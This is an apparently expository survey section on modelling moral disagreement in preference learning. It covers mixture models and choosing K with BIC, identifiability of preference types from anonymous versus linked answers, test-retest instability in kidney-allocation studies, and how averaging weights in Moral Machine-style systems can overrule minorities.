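A small neural network computes the shares, and each of the K scoring functions, called heads, is a simple layer on top of an existing reward model. For moral questions, such a model could give one outlook a large share on euthanasia and a small one on lying. However, a type now belongs to a single comparison rather than to a person. The system does not record who gave which answer, so it cannot use a person's first answer to interpret their second.

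The training also includes a penalty that pushes the shares on each prompt towards equality, to stop one head from getting nearly all of the share. This may keep a rare preference from disappearing, but it makes the fitted shares poor estimates of how many people hold each view. If 5% of annotators share a view, the penalty favours a fitted share above 5%.

In one test, Shen and colleagues scored each head on nine qualities of a reply, such as clarity and humour. The best head for each quality averaged 92.1% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for a single reward model and about 87% for a mixture with fixed shares. Some heads had learned almost opposite preferences. One was right about clarity 100% of the time and about humour 35% of the time, while another was right about clarity 28% of the time and about humour 95% of the time. However, the researchers had built the training data by mixing comparisons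 made on each quality separately, so the heads recovered different criteria for judging a reply. A single annotator could apply these criteria in turn, so the test provides little evidence about whether the method can find groups of people who disagree.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also sorts comparisons instead of people. It turns the text of each comparison into a list of numbers, groups similar lists and trains one reward model per group, so that a large group cannot outvote a small one. Whether this protects a minority depends on what the numbers capture. If they reflect the topic more than the choice, two people's opposite answers to the same question end up in the same group and still cancel out.

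*Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) groups moral situations into contexts based on how people judge them. In the study, 101 people chose to blame, support or stay neutral about actions in 300 short scenarios, covering euthanasia, killing to protect someone, two kinds of lying, stealing and illegal protest. For each action, the system, COMETH, compares the distribution of judgments on a new scenario with the average distribution in each existing context. If the closest context is similar enough, the scenario joins it; otherwise, it starts a new one. The system also merges contexts that have become nearly identical. A second component predicts a scenario's context from features of its description. The full system matched the majority judgment in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% for language models prompted directly.

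Unlike sorting people into types, this approach accounts for how the same person may condemn a killing in one situation and support it in another. But it can also understate minority views. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. About 18% of respondents blamed the farmer and 59% supported him. COMETH placed the scenario in a context where the average share of blame was 8%, less than half the share recorded for the scenario itself. The researchers then graded predictions only against the majority judgment. A context also doesn't show whether the people who blamed the farmer are the same people who dissent elsewhere, as a preference type would.

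### People between types

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places people on a continuum. Its model learns K prototypes, which are typical sets of preferences, and describes each person as a blend of them. With prototypes at +2 and −2, a person who is 75% the first and 25% the second has a weight of 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = +1. The 75% describes the makeup of her preferences, and more answers from her only make it more exact. In a mixture model, a 75% chance of belonging to a type reflects uncertainty about which type she belongs to, and more answers will usually push the figure towards 0 or 100%.

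Ana and Ben could therefore keep their different weights, but the model can't give anyone a weight outside the range of its prototypes. No blend of +2 and −2 gives Chloe's −4, so the model would represent her as more moderate than she is unless it learned a more extreme prototype. A few people like her may have too little influence on the fit for that to happen.

PAL has two versions. PAL-A gives each person an ideal point in a space of possible replies and predicts that they will prefer whichever reply is closer to it. In PAL-B, what a person is looking for also depends on the prompt. The space and the prototypes are trained on everyone's answers, so the system only has to learn each new person's blend of prototypes. Chen and colleagues tested this on pairs of summaries, in data where a majority always preferred the longer summary and a minority always preferred the shorter. With two prototypes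 and ten comparisons from each new person, PAL-B predicted the new people's other choices with 91.6% accuracy, compared with 55.4% for a standard method that learns one set of preferences for everyone. This task is easier than modelling someone who has mixed views about age, law and duty, because the two groups differed only on length and their preferences were perfectly consistent.

### Choosing K, and how small types disappear

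Adding a type almost always improves the fit to the answers already collected, so analysts need a rule for when to stop. One option is to hold back some answers and keep the K that predicts them best. Another is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where lower is better:

BIC = (number of parameters) × ln(number of people) − 2 × (log-likelihood)

The log-likelihood measures how well the model fits the answers, and the other term penalises complexity. *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Euthanasia in Türkiye* used BIC to compare mixtures fitted to physicians' answers to eleven statements about the ethics of euthanasia. The mixture with three types had the lowest BIC, at 5,208.5, compared with 5,237.8 for two types and 5,280.7 for four. In the largest type, with 52.4% of the physicians, the probability of agreeing that the law should allow euthanasia for terminally ill patients who request it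 was 0.88. In the smallest, with 20.3%, the probability of disagreeing was 0.82. The number of types depends on the independence assumption, even though these look like real moral groups. Another statement made almost the same claim about competent patients who request euthanasia, and physicians who treat the two as one question will answer them alike. A mixture can explain such matching answers only through its types, which can lead BIC to favour too many of them.

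Different rules for choosing the number of types can also give different answers. *People's preferences for self‐management support*, a study of patients' choices, notes that no criterion is universally accepted. Its researchers considered BIC and a similar measure, along with overall fit and the model's simplicity, before choosing three types.

The penalty for complexity affects small types most. Suppose that 300 people each answer four plain dilemmas about a child and an elderly person, plus dilemmas on other matters. A minority has a weight of −2 on age, the majority has +2, and they agree about everything else. In a model with 18 features, a second type adds 18 weights and one share. Adding these 19 parameters improves BIC only if they raise the log-likelihood by at least 19 × ln(300) / 2 ≈ 54.

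| Minority share | Number of people | Expected rise in log-likelihood | Does BIC favour a second type? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 131 | Yes |
| 10% | 30 | 70 | Yes |
| 5% | 15 | 33 | No |

The 15 people disagree with the majority just as strongly as the 60 do, but there are so few of them that giving them their own type improves the fit by less than BIC's penalty for the extra parameters. The survey would need about 550 people for a model that separates a 5% minority to have the better BIC. With fewer people, the analyst reports a single type and treats the dissenters' answers as noise.

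Fixing K in advance can also leave a minority without its own group, because splitting the majority may fit the data better. For example, a population might include 45 people with a weight of +3, 45 with +1 and 10 with −1, and a method might divide them into two groups to minimize the total squared distance from the group means. Grouping the 10 dissenters separately gives a total of 90, while separating the people at +3 from everyone else gives about 33, so the method produces the second split. The dissenters are then in a group with a mean of +0.64, and the system predicts that they will spare the child.

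A designer can guard against this by starting with too many types. Shen and colleagues found that too small a K reduced accuracy, while too large a K did little harm at first because the surplus heads received small shares. However, with a larger K their system needed more labelled examples to learn which head to use. They suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated. Merging is risky for moral preferences, because a minority that differs from the majority only about age will agree with it on most dilemmas, so the two heads will look nearly redundant. *MoPLEx* (2026) shows that even with the right K, short rankings can make the types impossible to recover.

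More types also require more answers from each person. The simulations in the first version of *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) varied both K and the true number of types. Accuracy approached 100% as K reached the true number, if each simulated user had answered enough questions. When users had answered too few, a model with several prototypes could do worse than a model with one.

On real comparisons of summaries, the same researchers found almost no benefit from a larger K. Accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. The researchers point to how such datasets are made, so the result may not mean that people largely agree about summaries. Annotators often follow a strict rubric, which leaves little room for their own preferences. In a similar dataset of images, different people who judged the same pair agreed 94% of the time. The team that collected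 the summary data also kept only annotators who agreed with its own judgments often enough, which excluded people with different standards before anyone chose K.

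## When can the types in a mixture be recovered from people's answers?

Suppose two populations choose between outcomes A and B. In the indifferent population, everybody picks at random. In the divided population, half the people always choose A and half always choose B. A survey that takes one anonymous answer from each person will find 50% for A in both, and surveying more people would not help tell them apart. The populations can be distinguished if each person answers two equivalent questions and the survey records which answers came from the same person. Each person's two answers will always match in the divided population, but only half the time in the indifferent one.

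A model is identifiable if different parameter settings always give the observable data different probabilities, so that unlimited data of that kind would determine the parameters. Identifiability therefore depends on what a survey records as well as on the model. A larger survey would have found the 5% minority that BIC overlooked, but no amount of the same kind of data can determine the parameters of a model that is not identifiable. Statisticians ignore the order of the types, since swapping the names "type 1" and "type 2" changes nothing. They also often settle for generic identifiability, which allows exceptions if parameters drawn at random have probability zero of being among them.

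### One question, asked once or repeated

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a third population that also produces 50%, made up of people who would rather not choose but toss a coin because the survey forces them to answer. They prove that anonymous forced choices determine how far a population leans towards A, but not the source of the disagreement. If 70% of answers favour A, between 0 and 60% of all answers could come from people who would have declined to choose. The lasting disagreement between people could be between 0 and 0.84, on a scale where the divided population scores 1. The Moral Machine also forces a choice.

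Repeated answers from the same person narrow down the possible mixtures. In the earlier 80/20 population, with weights of +2 and −2 on sparing the child, two people picked at random answer a plain dilemma differently about 40% of the time, but one person who answers it twice gives different answers only 21% of the time. If everybody had the same weight, the two figures would be equal. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between them is exactly half their measure of lasting disagreement.

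It takes more data to recover the types themselves. The two populations below look the same when each person answers twice.

| Population | Majority | Minority | Answers for the child | Same answer twice | Child exactly twice in three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, firm minority | 80%, who choose the child 88% of the time | 20%, who do so 12% of the time | 73% | 79% | 23% |
| Large, mild minority | 60%, who choose the child 98% of the time | 40%, who do so 36% of the time | 73% | 79% | 14% |

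Recovering two types takes three answers per person to equivalent questions, because there are three unknowns (two choice probabilities and one share) and each answer adds one equation. By the same count, K types need 2K − 1 answers per person. A Moral Machine session has only two age dilemmas, one fewer than two types require.

### Anonymous comparisons among many options

The discussion so far has treated each question separately. A choice model such as Bradley–Terry links different questions, which can sometimes make up for not knowing who gave each answer. In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry types is generically identifiable from anonymous comparisons if there are at least five options. Four options are too few because there are more unknowns than pairs. Only differences between scores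 matter, so each type has three free scores, and the first type's share of the mixture brings the total to seven unknowns, but four options form only six pairs. Five options give nine unknowns and ten pairs. Having more pairs than unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution, and the proof needed algebraic geometry.

Some of the exceptions matter for moral questions. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) considers a population in which half the people have one set of weights and the other half have the exact opposite. If each person answers once, every possible comparison comes out at 50%, whatever the weights are. The argument extends to groups of unequal size, because one person at +2 and another at −2 give, on average, one answer for each side, as do two indifferent people. On plain age dilemmas, the 80/20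 population therefore gives the same results as one with 60% at +2 and 40% indifferent, so these results can't distinguish a firm minority of 20% from a larger group with no opinion.

The minority may become detectable again when a dilemma combines age with a feature everyone agrees on. Suppose the child is also a pedestrian, and everyone gives that a weight of +1. The 80/20 population now chooses the child 82% of the time, and the population with 40% indifferent to age does so 86% of the time. These figures differ only because the logistic curve bends. If real choice probabilities depart from the curve by a few percentage points, the analyst may miss a minority or find one that does not exist. Analysts can therefore recover types from anonymous comparisons in theory, but the result depends heavily on the logistic formula, which researchers usually choose for convenience.

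### Rankings

A ranking contains more information than a single comparison because it gives several comparisons from the same person. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. In this model, a person picks a top option with probability proportional to its value, removes it from the list, and repeats until nothing is left.

Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved that k types are not identifiable from complete rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer options. Two types therefore need at least four options, and they proved that four are enough. Their proof also shows how to construct different populations that cannot be told apart from their rankings. In the following example, people rank three outcomes: sparing a child, sparing a man and sparing a woman. Everyone is indifferent between the man and the woman. Someone with no preference among the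 three would rank the child first 33% of the time.

| Population | Share of each type | Chance of ranking the child first |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone favours the child | 70% | 40% |
| | 30% | 80% |
| A fifth are against | 80% | 60% |
| | 20% | 20% |

In both populations, the child comes first in 52% of rankings, second in 29% and third in 19%. If each person gives one ranking, even unlimited data cannot show whether a fifth of the population is against favouring the child. There are again too few equations, because only the child's position is informative here. The shares for its three positions give two independent equations, but the two types have three unknowns.

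Generic identifiability allows many more types. Zhao and colleagues proved that it holds for rankings of m options, with m at least six, when:

k ≤ ⌊(m − 2) / 2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial, so six options are enough for two types, eight for six types and ten for 24. They also caution against an earlier political science study that fitted four types to Irish voters' rankings of five candidates and interpreted them as voting blocs. Four types are not identifiable from five options, and the generic result does not cover that case, so quite different blocs might fit the same votes equally well.

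Surveys rarely ask everyone to rank the same short list. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) showed that the generic condition still holds when people rank sets of options drawn from a larger pool, with m as the size of each set. In one of its studies, 13 pairs of people ranked video clips of a robot putting a banana on a shelf, six at a time, and the algorithm received the rankings without a record of which member of the pair gave each one. The researchers measured how well the fitted model predicted further rankings, so the study does not show whether the model correctly separated the two people's preferences. The method also needs the number of types in advance. To meet the condition for three moral types, volunteers would have to rank eight accidents at a time, which is demanding.

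These results are for models that give every option its own score. In *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences*, Zhao, Liu and Xia (2020) proved that a mixture of two types is also generically identifiable when scores are calculated from weighted features and there are four or more options. This holds even if many people rank only their favourites, as long as some people rank everything. They left the case of three or more types open. Their proof also requires that no feature's differences between options can be calculated from those of the other features. Moral dilemmas can easily break this condition. If every dilemma is a choice between sparing some pedestrians and sparing the same number of passengers, adding the same amount to the weights on both groups changes no prediction. One analyst could then report that people value pedestrians, and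 another that people object to sparing passengers, and their models would predict every answer equally well.

### Choosing the best of three

For surveys that cannot link answers, Chidambaram and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy: offering three options instead of two. Suppose people choose whether to spare two children, one child and one elderly person, or two elderly people. If half have a weight of +2 per child and half have −2, only 12% choose the mixed pair, because each group prefers one of the extremes, compared with 33% if everyone is indifferent.

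They support this with a theorem from econometrics, which shows that if scores are linear and choices follow the logistic model, one choice per person among three or more options is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights in the population. The theorem requires that the options' features vary continuously across questions, that people's weights are unrelated to the options they see, and that very large weights are rare enough. The theorem is compatible with the three-outcome example above because everyone there ranked the same three outcomes. However, Moral Machine features are whole numbers of characters, so the theorem would not directly apply even if the site offered a third option.

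In their test, simulated users had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites, and each user answered once. For each of the two opposite personalities, the best model in a mixture fitted to three-way choices predicted 58.4% of preferences correctly. With two-way choices, the figures were 51.5% and 55.0%. Models trained on large amounts of data labelled with the true personalities reached 76.0% and 77.3%. The third option helped, but the types were still hard to learn, and identifiability guarantees success only with unlimited data.

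They also prove that binary answers can identify one person's weights if that person makes enough varied comparisons, at least as many as there are features. They consider this impractical for realistic reward models, which have thousands of features. A survey meant only to find a few types needs far fewer comparisons per person, because people of the same type effectively pool their answers. Two answers from each person are enough to distinguish the equally divided population from an indifferent one, since people at +2 or −2 repeat their answer to a plain dilemma 79% of the time.

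### Why the average reward is out of reach too

An analyst who wants to know only which option is best on average still generally needs some information about the annotators. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, without such information, no method can reliably learn the ranking of options by average reward when there are at least two options and two types.

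The result holds because anonymous data give the average of people's choice probabilities, while the target is the average of their scores, and the curve relating probability to score is not straight. The average weight of Ana, Ben and Chloe favours the elderly person, but their pooled answers look the same as those of a population where everyone slightly favours the child. A method that uses only anonymous answers must make the same recommendation in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

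This rules out a method that works for every population, but stronger assumptions can still help. If scores are linear in known features, the analyst can ask about options that differ very little, where the curve is almost straight. Suppose swerving changes each person's risk of death by only ten percentage points, so all the gaps shrink to a tenth of their size. Ana, Ben and Chloe would then choose the child 49.2% of the time, which is on the correct side of 50%. Distinguishing that from an even split would take about 16,000 answers, and real people might ignore such a small difference in risk.

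Linking two answers from the same person is a more practical source of information. Shirali and colleagues proved that without such links, a broad class of methods, including most practical ones, cannot consistently estimate how much rewards vary between people. With links, the analyst can take the share of people who choose the child twice and subtract the square of the share of all answers that choose the child. The result is the variance of people's choice probabilities. Dividing it by the squared slope of the curve gives an approximate variance of their scores. The approximation is poor when preferences are strong. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, it gives 2.4, but the true variance is 6.9.

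### Two anchor questions

Some reward models store a mean and a spread for each response, so that they can represent a reply that divides people. The chance that one reply beats another is then the area under the normal curve up to:

(mean of first − mean of second) / √(spread of first² + spread of second²)

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and every spread by the same number leaves this fraction unchanged. Adding a constant to every mean also has no effect. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether people disagree a little about replies of similar quality or a lot about replies of very different quality.

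They fix this by asking two anchor questions about each response: whether its quality exceeds a low threshold, and whether it exceeds a high one. For a moral action, the questions might be "Is this at least tolerable?" and "Is this clearly right?", with the thresholds set at 1 and 2. Suppose 84% of people answer yes to the first question and 50% answer yes to the second. In a normal distribution, half the values lie above the mean, so the mean is 2. About 84% lie above the point one standard deviation below the mean, so the standard deviation is 1. If only 69% had called the action tolerable, the mean would still be 2 but the standard deviation would be 2. In general, the two percentages give two equations, which can be solved for the mean and standard deviation.

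This assumes that everyone means the same thing by "tolerable", but a strict person may mean something different. The spread also combines lasting disagreement between people with each person's wavering, and only repeated answers from the same people can separate the two. A single normal distribution also cannot show whether the disagreement comes from two opposed types. In their experiments on four chatbot datasets, Fang and colleagues took the anchor labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. Adding the labels improved the performance of the reward models they trained, but the scale of the estimated spread then depended on the judgments of the models that supplied the labels, so the spread does not directly measure how much people disagree.

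### What a data collector must record

The most important item to record is a stable pseudonymous identifier, a random code that stays the same whenever a person returns but need not reveal who they are. If a dataset keeps only the majority label or the share of votes for each comparison, it no longer shows which answers came from the same person, and nobody can restore that information later.

The collector also needs several answers from each person on any issue where types may differ. By the count above, finding two types takes at least three equivalent questions per issue, and finding three types takes at least five. Asking each person about 13 unrelated issues would give the same number of answers but much less information about any one division.

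Some questions should be repeated, with enough changes and far enough apart that people do not just remember their first answer. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeats from a smaller calibration group to keep the cost down. In the 80/20 population, people match their own earlier answer 79% of the time and a random stranger's answer 60% of the time. With repeats from 100 people, that gap is more than four standard errors. Saravanan and colleagues also recommend letting some participants decline to choose, because researchers cannot tell from repeats whether a person is torn between two options or rejects the question.

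Linking a person's answers creates a privacy risk, since a long record of someone's views on euthanasia or abortion is easier to trace to them than a single vote. If a collector cannot keep identifiers for that reason, rankings of four or more options, or choices among three, still provide at least some evidence about types in each response.

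## Could disagreement between people be noise or a change of mind?

In the invented 80/20 population, people repeat their earlier answer to a plain dilemma 79% of the time. Real people also sometimes change their answers, so two people who appear to disagree might agree if a researcher asked them again.

### The same question, asked again

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had people rate six dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, then rate them again six to eight days later. For the average dilemma, 49% of participants changed their rating, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the seven-point scale. The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, similar to those for other tests of moral judgment.

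Kidney allocation has been the main test case for pairwise comparisons. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people online which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Their larger study had ten sessions of 60 comparisons over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make repeats harder to recognise. Of 82 recruits, 52 gave enough answers to analyse. On three easy comparisons, almost everyone agreed and almost nobody changed their answer. On three hard ones, 12% to 14% of answers differed from the person's own usual choice. Only five of the 52 people always made their usual choice.

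*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study with more people. The analysis included 404 participants who had completed at least three valid sessions, usually about two days apart. Between 6% and 20% of answers differed from the person's usual choice, depending on the comparison. Both kidney studies gave hypothetical cases to lay people, and doctors or patients might change their answers more or less often.

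Rushing does not seem to explain why people changed their answers. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' hard comparisons, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they stuck with it. They were also least consistent when their estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement is wavering. In that same comparison, 53% of all answers favoured one patient, so answers from two random people would differ about 50% of the time. A person who makes their usual choice with probability s gives two different answers with probability 2s(1 − s). The average of s was 0.864 and its standard deviation was 0.144, so the average chance of a mismatch is:

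2 × (0.864 − 0.864² − 0.144²) ≈ 0.19

Wavering therefore accounts for roughly two-fifths of the disagreement on this question (0.19 out of 0.50). The rest comes from differences between people that lasted for the two weeks of the study. The question was one of the hardest comparisons, chosen because people disagreed about it.

### How a change of mind can look like a preference type

A mixture model assumes that each person keeps the same type. Suppose 100 people start with a weight of +2 on sparing a child rather than an elderly person, and 20 of them switch to −2 between two sessions. The first session's data show one type, and the second's show a 20% minority with the opposite preference. If an analyst combines the sessions, those 20 people chose the child half the time, and the model may fit them as an indifferent group with a weight of zero, although none of them was indifferent in either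 session. If the analyst can't identify returning participants, each of the 20 is counted as two people with opposite views.

Repeated questions can separate these cases if some repeats fall within a session and others in different sessions:

| Person | Two answers in one session match | Answers from the two sessions match |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a weight of +2 | 79% | 79% |
| Has no preference | 50% | 50% |
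| Switches from +2 to −2 between sessions | 79% | 21% |

The two kidney studies collected both kinds of repeat, but their main stability scores combine them. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions. Agreement between a person's models fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. If people were only wavering, agreement would be equally low at every interval, so the decline suggests that some preferences did change, though not much over two weeks.

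People also changed in different ways. Those who gave steady answers to the repeated comparisons tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor their later answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

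Another 153 people had both below-median stability in their answers and below-median agreement between their session models. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the 147 people who were steady on both measures. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since no model can predict random variation in a person's answers. But for the unsteady group, errors increased with time since training in three of four tests, which random variation alone would not cause.

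### Answers with no settled preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some of the feedback used to train chatbots records no preference. They distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but has to say something. A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as a misread task. Only the fourth kind, a genuine preference, should stay much the same when the question is asked differently.

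The four proposed tests for noise or a change of mind are repeating a question later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and asking several questions about the same value. These tests miss people who consistently interpret a word in their own way. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another who takes it to mean "comforting" can both pass while answering different questions.

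For the first test, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in the PRISM chatbot data where a person scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and only one as a genuine preference. One person scored the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100. These cases were selected for being inconsistent, so they do not show how common non-attitudes are. A score for a greeting also reveals little about anyone's morals.

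Their test of wording is closer to moral judgment and used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. When two prompts meant the same thing, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

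The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency is not symmetric noise that averages out. The link between inconsistency and lower ratings may partly reflect the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering also carries a risk for minorities, because if people with permissive views tend to score as inconsistent, a filter meant to remove noise will remove some of their views. Demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a check on social groups would probably not reveal the loss. Whether such filtering improves a reward model is still an open question, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge.

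### When one person holds conflicting standards

A person can also waver because their firm views conflict. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person as having several priorities, each with its own weight. Suppose someone gives equal weight to saving the most people and to protecting family, and must choose between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers. Each option gets 0.5 points, so the difference is zero. The difference is also zero when a runaway trolley must hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, because neither priority applies. A Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, so it predicts a coin toss in both cases. Flanigan and Si also use the total points across both options, which is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, to distinguish conflict from indifference.

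Researchers found at least one sign of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of 20 interviews about kidney allocation. They then simulated undecided people who were forced to choose, and who did so by tossing a coin, following their top priority or favouring whoever resembled them. The weights the learner estimated from these choices were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Its decisions lost at most 2.6% of the available value on average, but between 17% and 39% in the worst case. In one typical setting, the error in the weights after 100 questions was about a tenth as large when people could report indecision as when they had to choose. However, the simulated people reported their indecision accurately, and real people might use the option to avoid thinking.

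Some priorities concern a whole policy rather than any single case. Suppose two equal grants can each go to a woman's cousin or to a stranger, and she mainly wants each person to get one. Her preference for who gets the first grant depends on who gets the second. If she considers both possibilities for the second grant equally, equality gives her equally strong reasons to choose either person for the first. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of pairwise comparisons can then reveal how much weight she gives to equality. If she gives 90% of the weight to equality and 10% to favouring family, her answers look like those of someone who cares only about family. The learner therefore gives both grants to the cousin, which scores 0.10 by her standards, whereas splitting them scores 0.95.

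The exact cancellation depends on that even-handedness. If she assumed that the stranger would get the second grant, her answer about the first would reveal something. The problem also arises in milder forms. Someone who wants the cousin to get slightly more than half the grants may favour the cousin in each separate comparison, and the learner again gives the cousin every grant. Similarly, a person might accept sparing the young in any one accident but object to a car that always sacrifices the old.

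### When the model has the wrong form

Even a perfectly consistent person's answers can look like noise if the model does not match how they reason. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 American adults about kidney allocation, and ten used features in ways that a linear score cannot represent. Three cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Several counted waiting time only from about five years, because they had heard that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Others ignored small differences between patients. Four people changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments.

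A person who cares only whether a patient has dependents, not how many, is indifferent between a patient with four and a patient with one. A linear model with a weight of 0.7 per dependent would still give the patient with four an 89% chance of being chosen. A model can also treat choices that follow a firm rule as random errors. Repeated questions also help here, because if the person gives the same answer every time and the model keeps predicting a different one, the error is in the model.

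Boerstler and colleagues fitted a model to each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. Models from different sessions of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, and models of different people about 73%. The researchers also simulated people who applied a fixed list of priorities without error, and models of their separate sessions agreed only 89% of the time. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions could therefore come from fitting an imperfect model to 60 answers. The gap between 80% and 73% probably understates how much more people resemble themselves than others, because the models of different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions and so were more precise.

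### Letting an algorithm choose the questions

Active learning is meant to reduce the number of questions by choosing each one based on earlier answers. The most informative question is often one where the current model predicts a close call. Boerstler and colleagues point out that people's answers are least stable on these questions.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested how much this matters. They used only simulated people, who each answered up to 50 comparisons. They compared asking random questions with their better method, Bayesian active learning, which picks the question expected to reveal the most about the person's preferences.

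| Problem | Result compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Person switches to entirely new weights, 5 features | Worse at first, better within about 20 further questions |
| Same switch, 10 features | Similar or worse |
| Person follows if–then rules, model is linear | Little or no gain |
| Random error in the final comparison of scores | Better, even with a lot of noise |
| Weights vary randomly from one question to the next | Similar in most cases |

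The method has trouble after a change of mind because it chose its questions using answers that no longer apply. The two kinds of noise probably lead to different results because asking about patients who differ more can overcome a fixed amount of error, but when the weights vary, it also makes the answers noisier. The simulations show which kinds of instability would cause trouble, but not how common each kind is among real people.

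### Does noise cancel in a large average?

Defenders of averaging can reply that wavering matters little when many people answer. Boerstler and colleagues say the instability makes it difficult to be certain which patient the group prefers in the hard comparison, where 53% of answers favoured one patient. However, with 52 people answering about 20 times each, wavering adds only about one percentage point to the standard error of that 53%, while the choice of which people to ask adds about five. The main problem is the small sample, and recruiting more people would reduce both sources of error.

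Noise cancels out only partly, because it also pulls the result towards an even split. If 70% of people favour an option and everyone gives the opposite answer 14% of the time, 64% of the answers will favour it. The majority still wins if both sides waver equally and less than half the time, but it can lose if it wavers more than the minority. Ana and Ben lost this way in the pooled answers when they favoured the child only weakly and Chloe firmly favoured the elderly person.

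Systematic effects do not cancel out either. If a particular wording makes most people more lenient, collecting a thousand more answers to the same wording only gives a more precise estimate of the lenient result. The same applies if most people drift in one direction as they tire. Averaging across people also does little for a tool meant to reflect one person's views. Reducing the noise in that case requires more answers from that person.

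## What happens to a minority when everyone's preference weights are averaged?

Even if a system knew everyone's weights exactly, it would still have to turn them into one decision. The best-known method for moral dilemmas is to average the weights. The effect on a minority depends mainly on how far its preferences are from the majority's and on how much each person's weights count in the average.

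### Four steps from answers to a decision

Noothigattu and colleagues built their system from 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors. It has four steps:

1. Collect pairwise comparisons from each person.
2. Fit a separate Thurstone–Mosteller model to each person's answers.
3. Average everyone's weights to get a single summary model.
4. When a dilemma arises, score the options with the averaged weights and choose the highest.

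Only the last step happens in the car, which has a fraction of a second to decide and could not consult 1.3 million models.

Besides speed, Noothigattu and colleagues gave two mathematical reasons for averaging. The averaged weights give every option a score as close as possible to the mean of everyone's scores. Averaging also removes the need to choose a voting rule. Common rules such as plurality and Borda count can pick different winners from the same votes, so a designer would normally have to justify choosing one. They proved that the highest-scoring option in the summary model wins, or at least ties, under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking.

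However, this theorem applies to the summary model, not to the 1.3 million people. In that model, everyone has the same weights, and votes differ only through random variation. The voting rules all agree because averaging has already removed the lasting disagreements that could have led the rules to different results.

A third argument is that averaging maximises total welfare. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) relied on this argument in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They asked 26 people to compare the overall results of different ways of allocating donor hearts, scaled each person's six weights to add up to 1, averaged the weights across people and designed a policy to maximise the resulting score. In simulations, their policy achieved 95% of the score of a policy with perfect foresight, compared with 66%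 for current US policy. Both figures use the averaged weights, so they do not measure how well the policy served any one respondent. The mean weight on transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients, such as those with blood type O, was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Since no weight could be negative, a few people must have given these transplants much more weight than the rest did.

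### What 98.2% accuracy measures

The averaged weights picked the same option as a Borda vote of the fitted models in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of dilemmas with ten. With two options, the Borda winner is the one with more than half of the predicted choices, so the averaged weights went against the predicted majority in about 1.8% of those dilemmas. A system could score 100% on this test while overruling the same 30% of people in every dispute.

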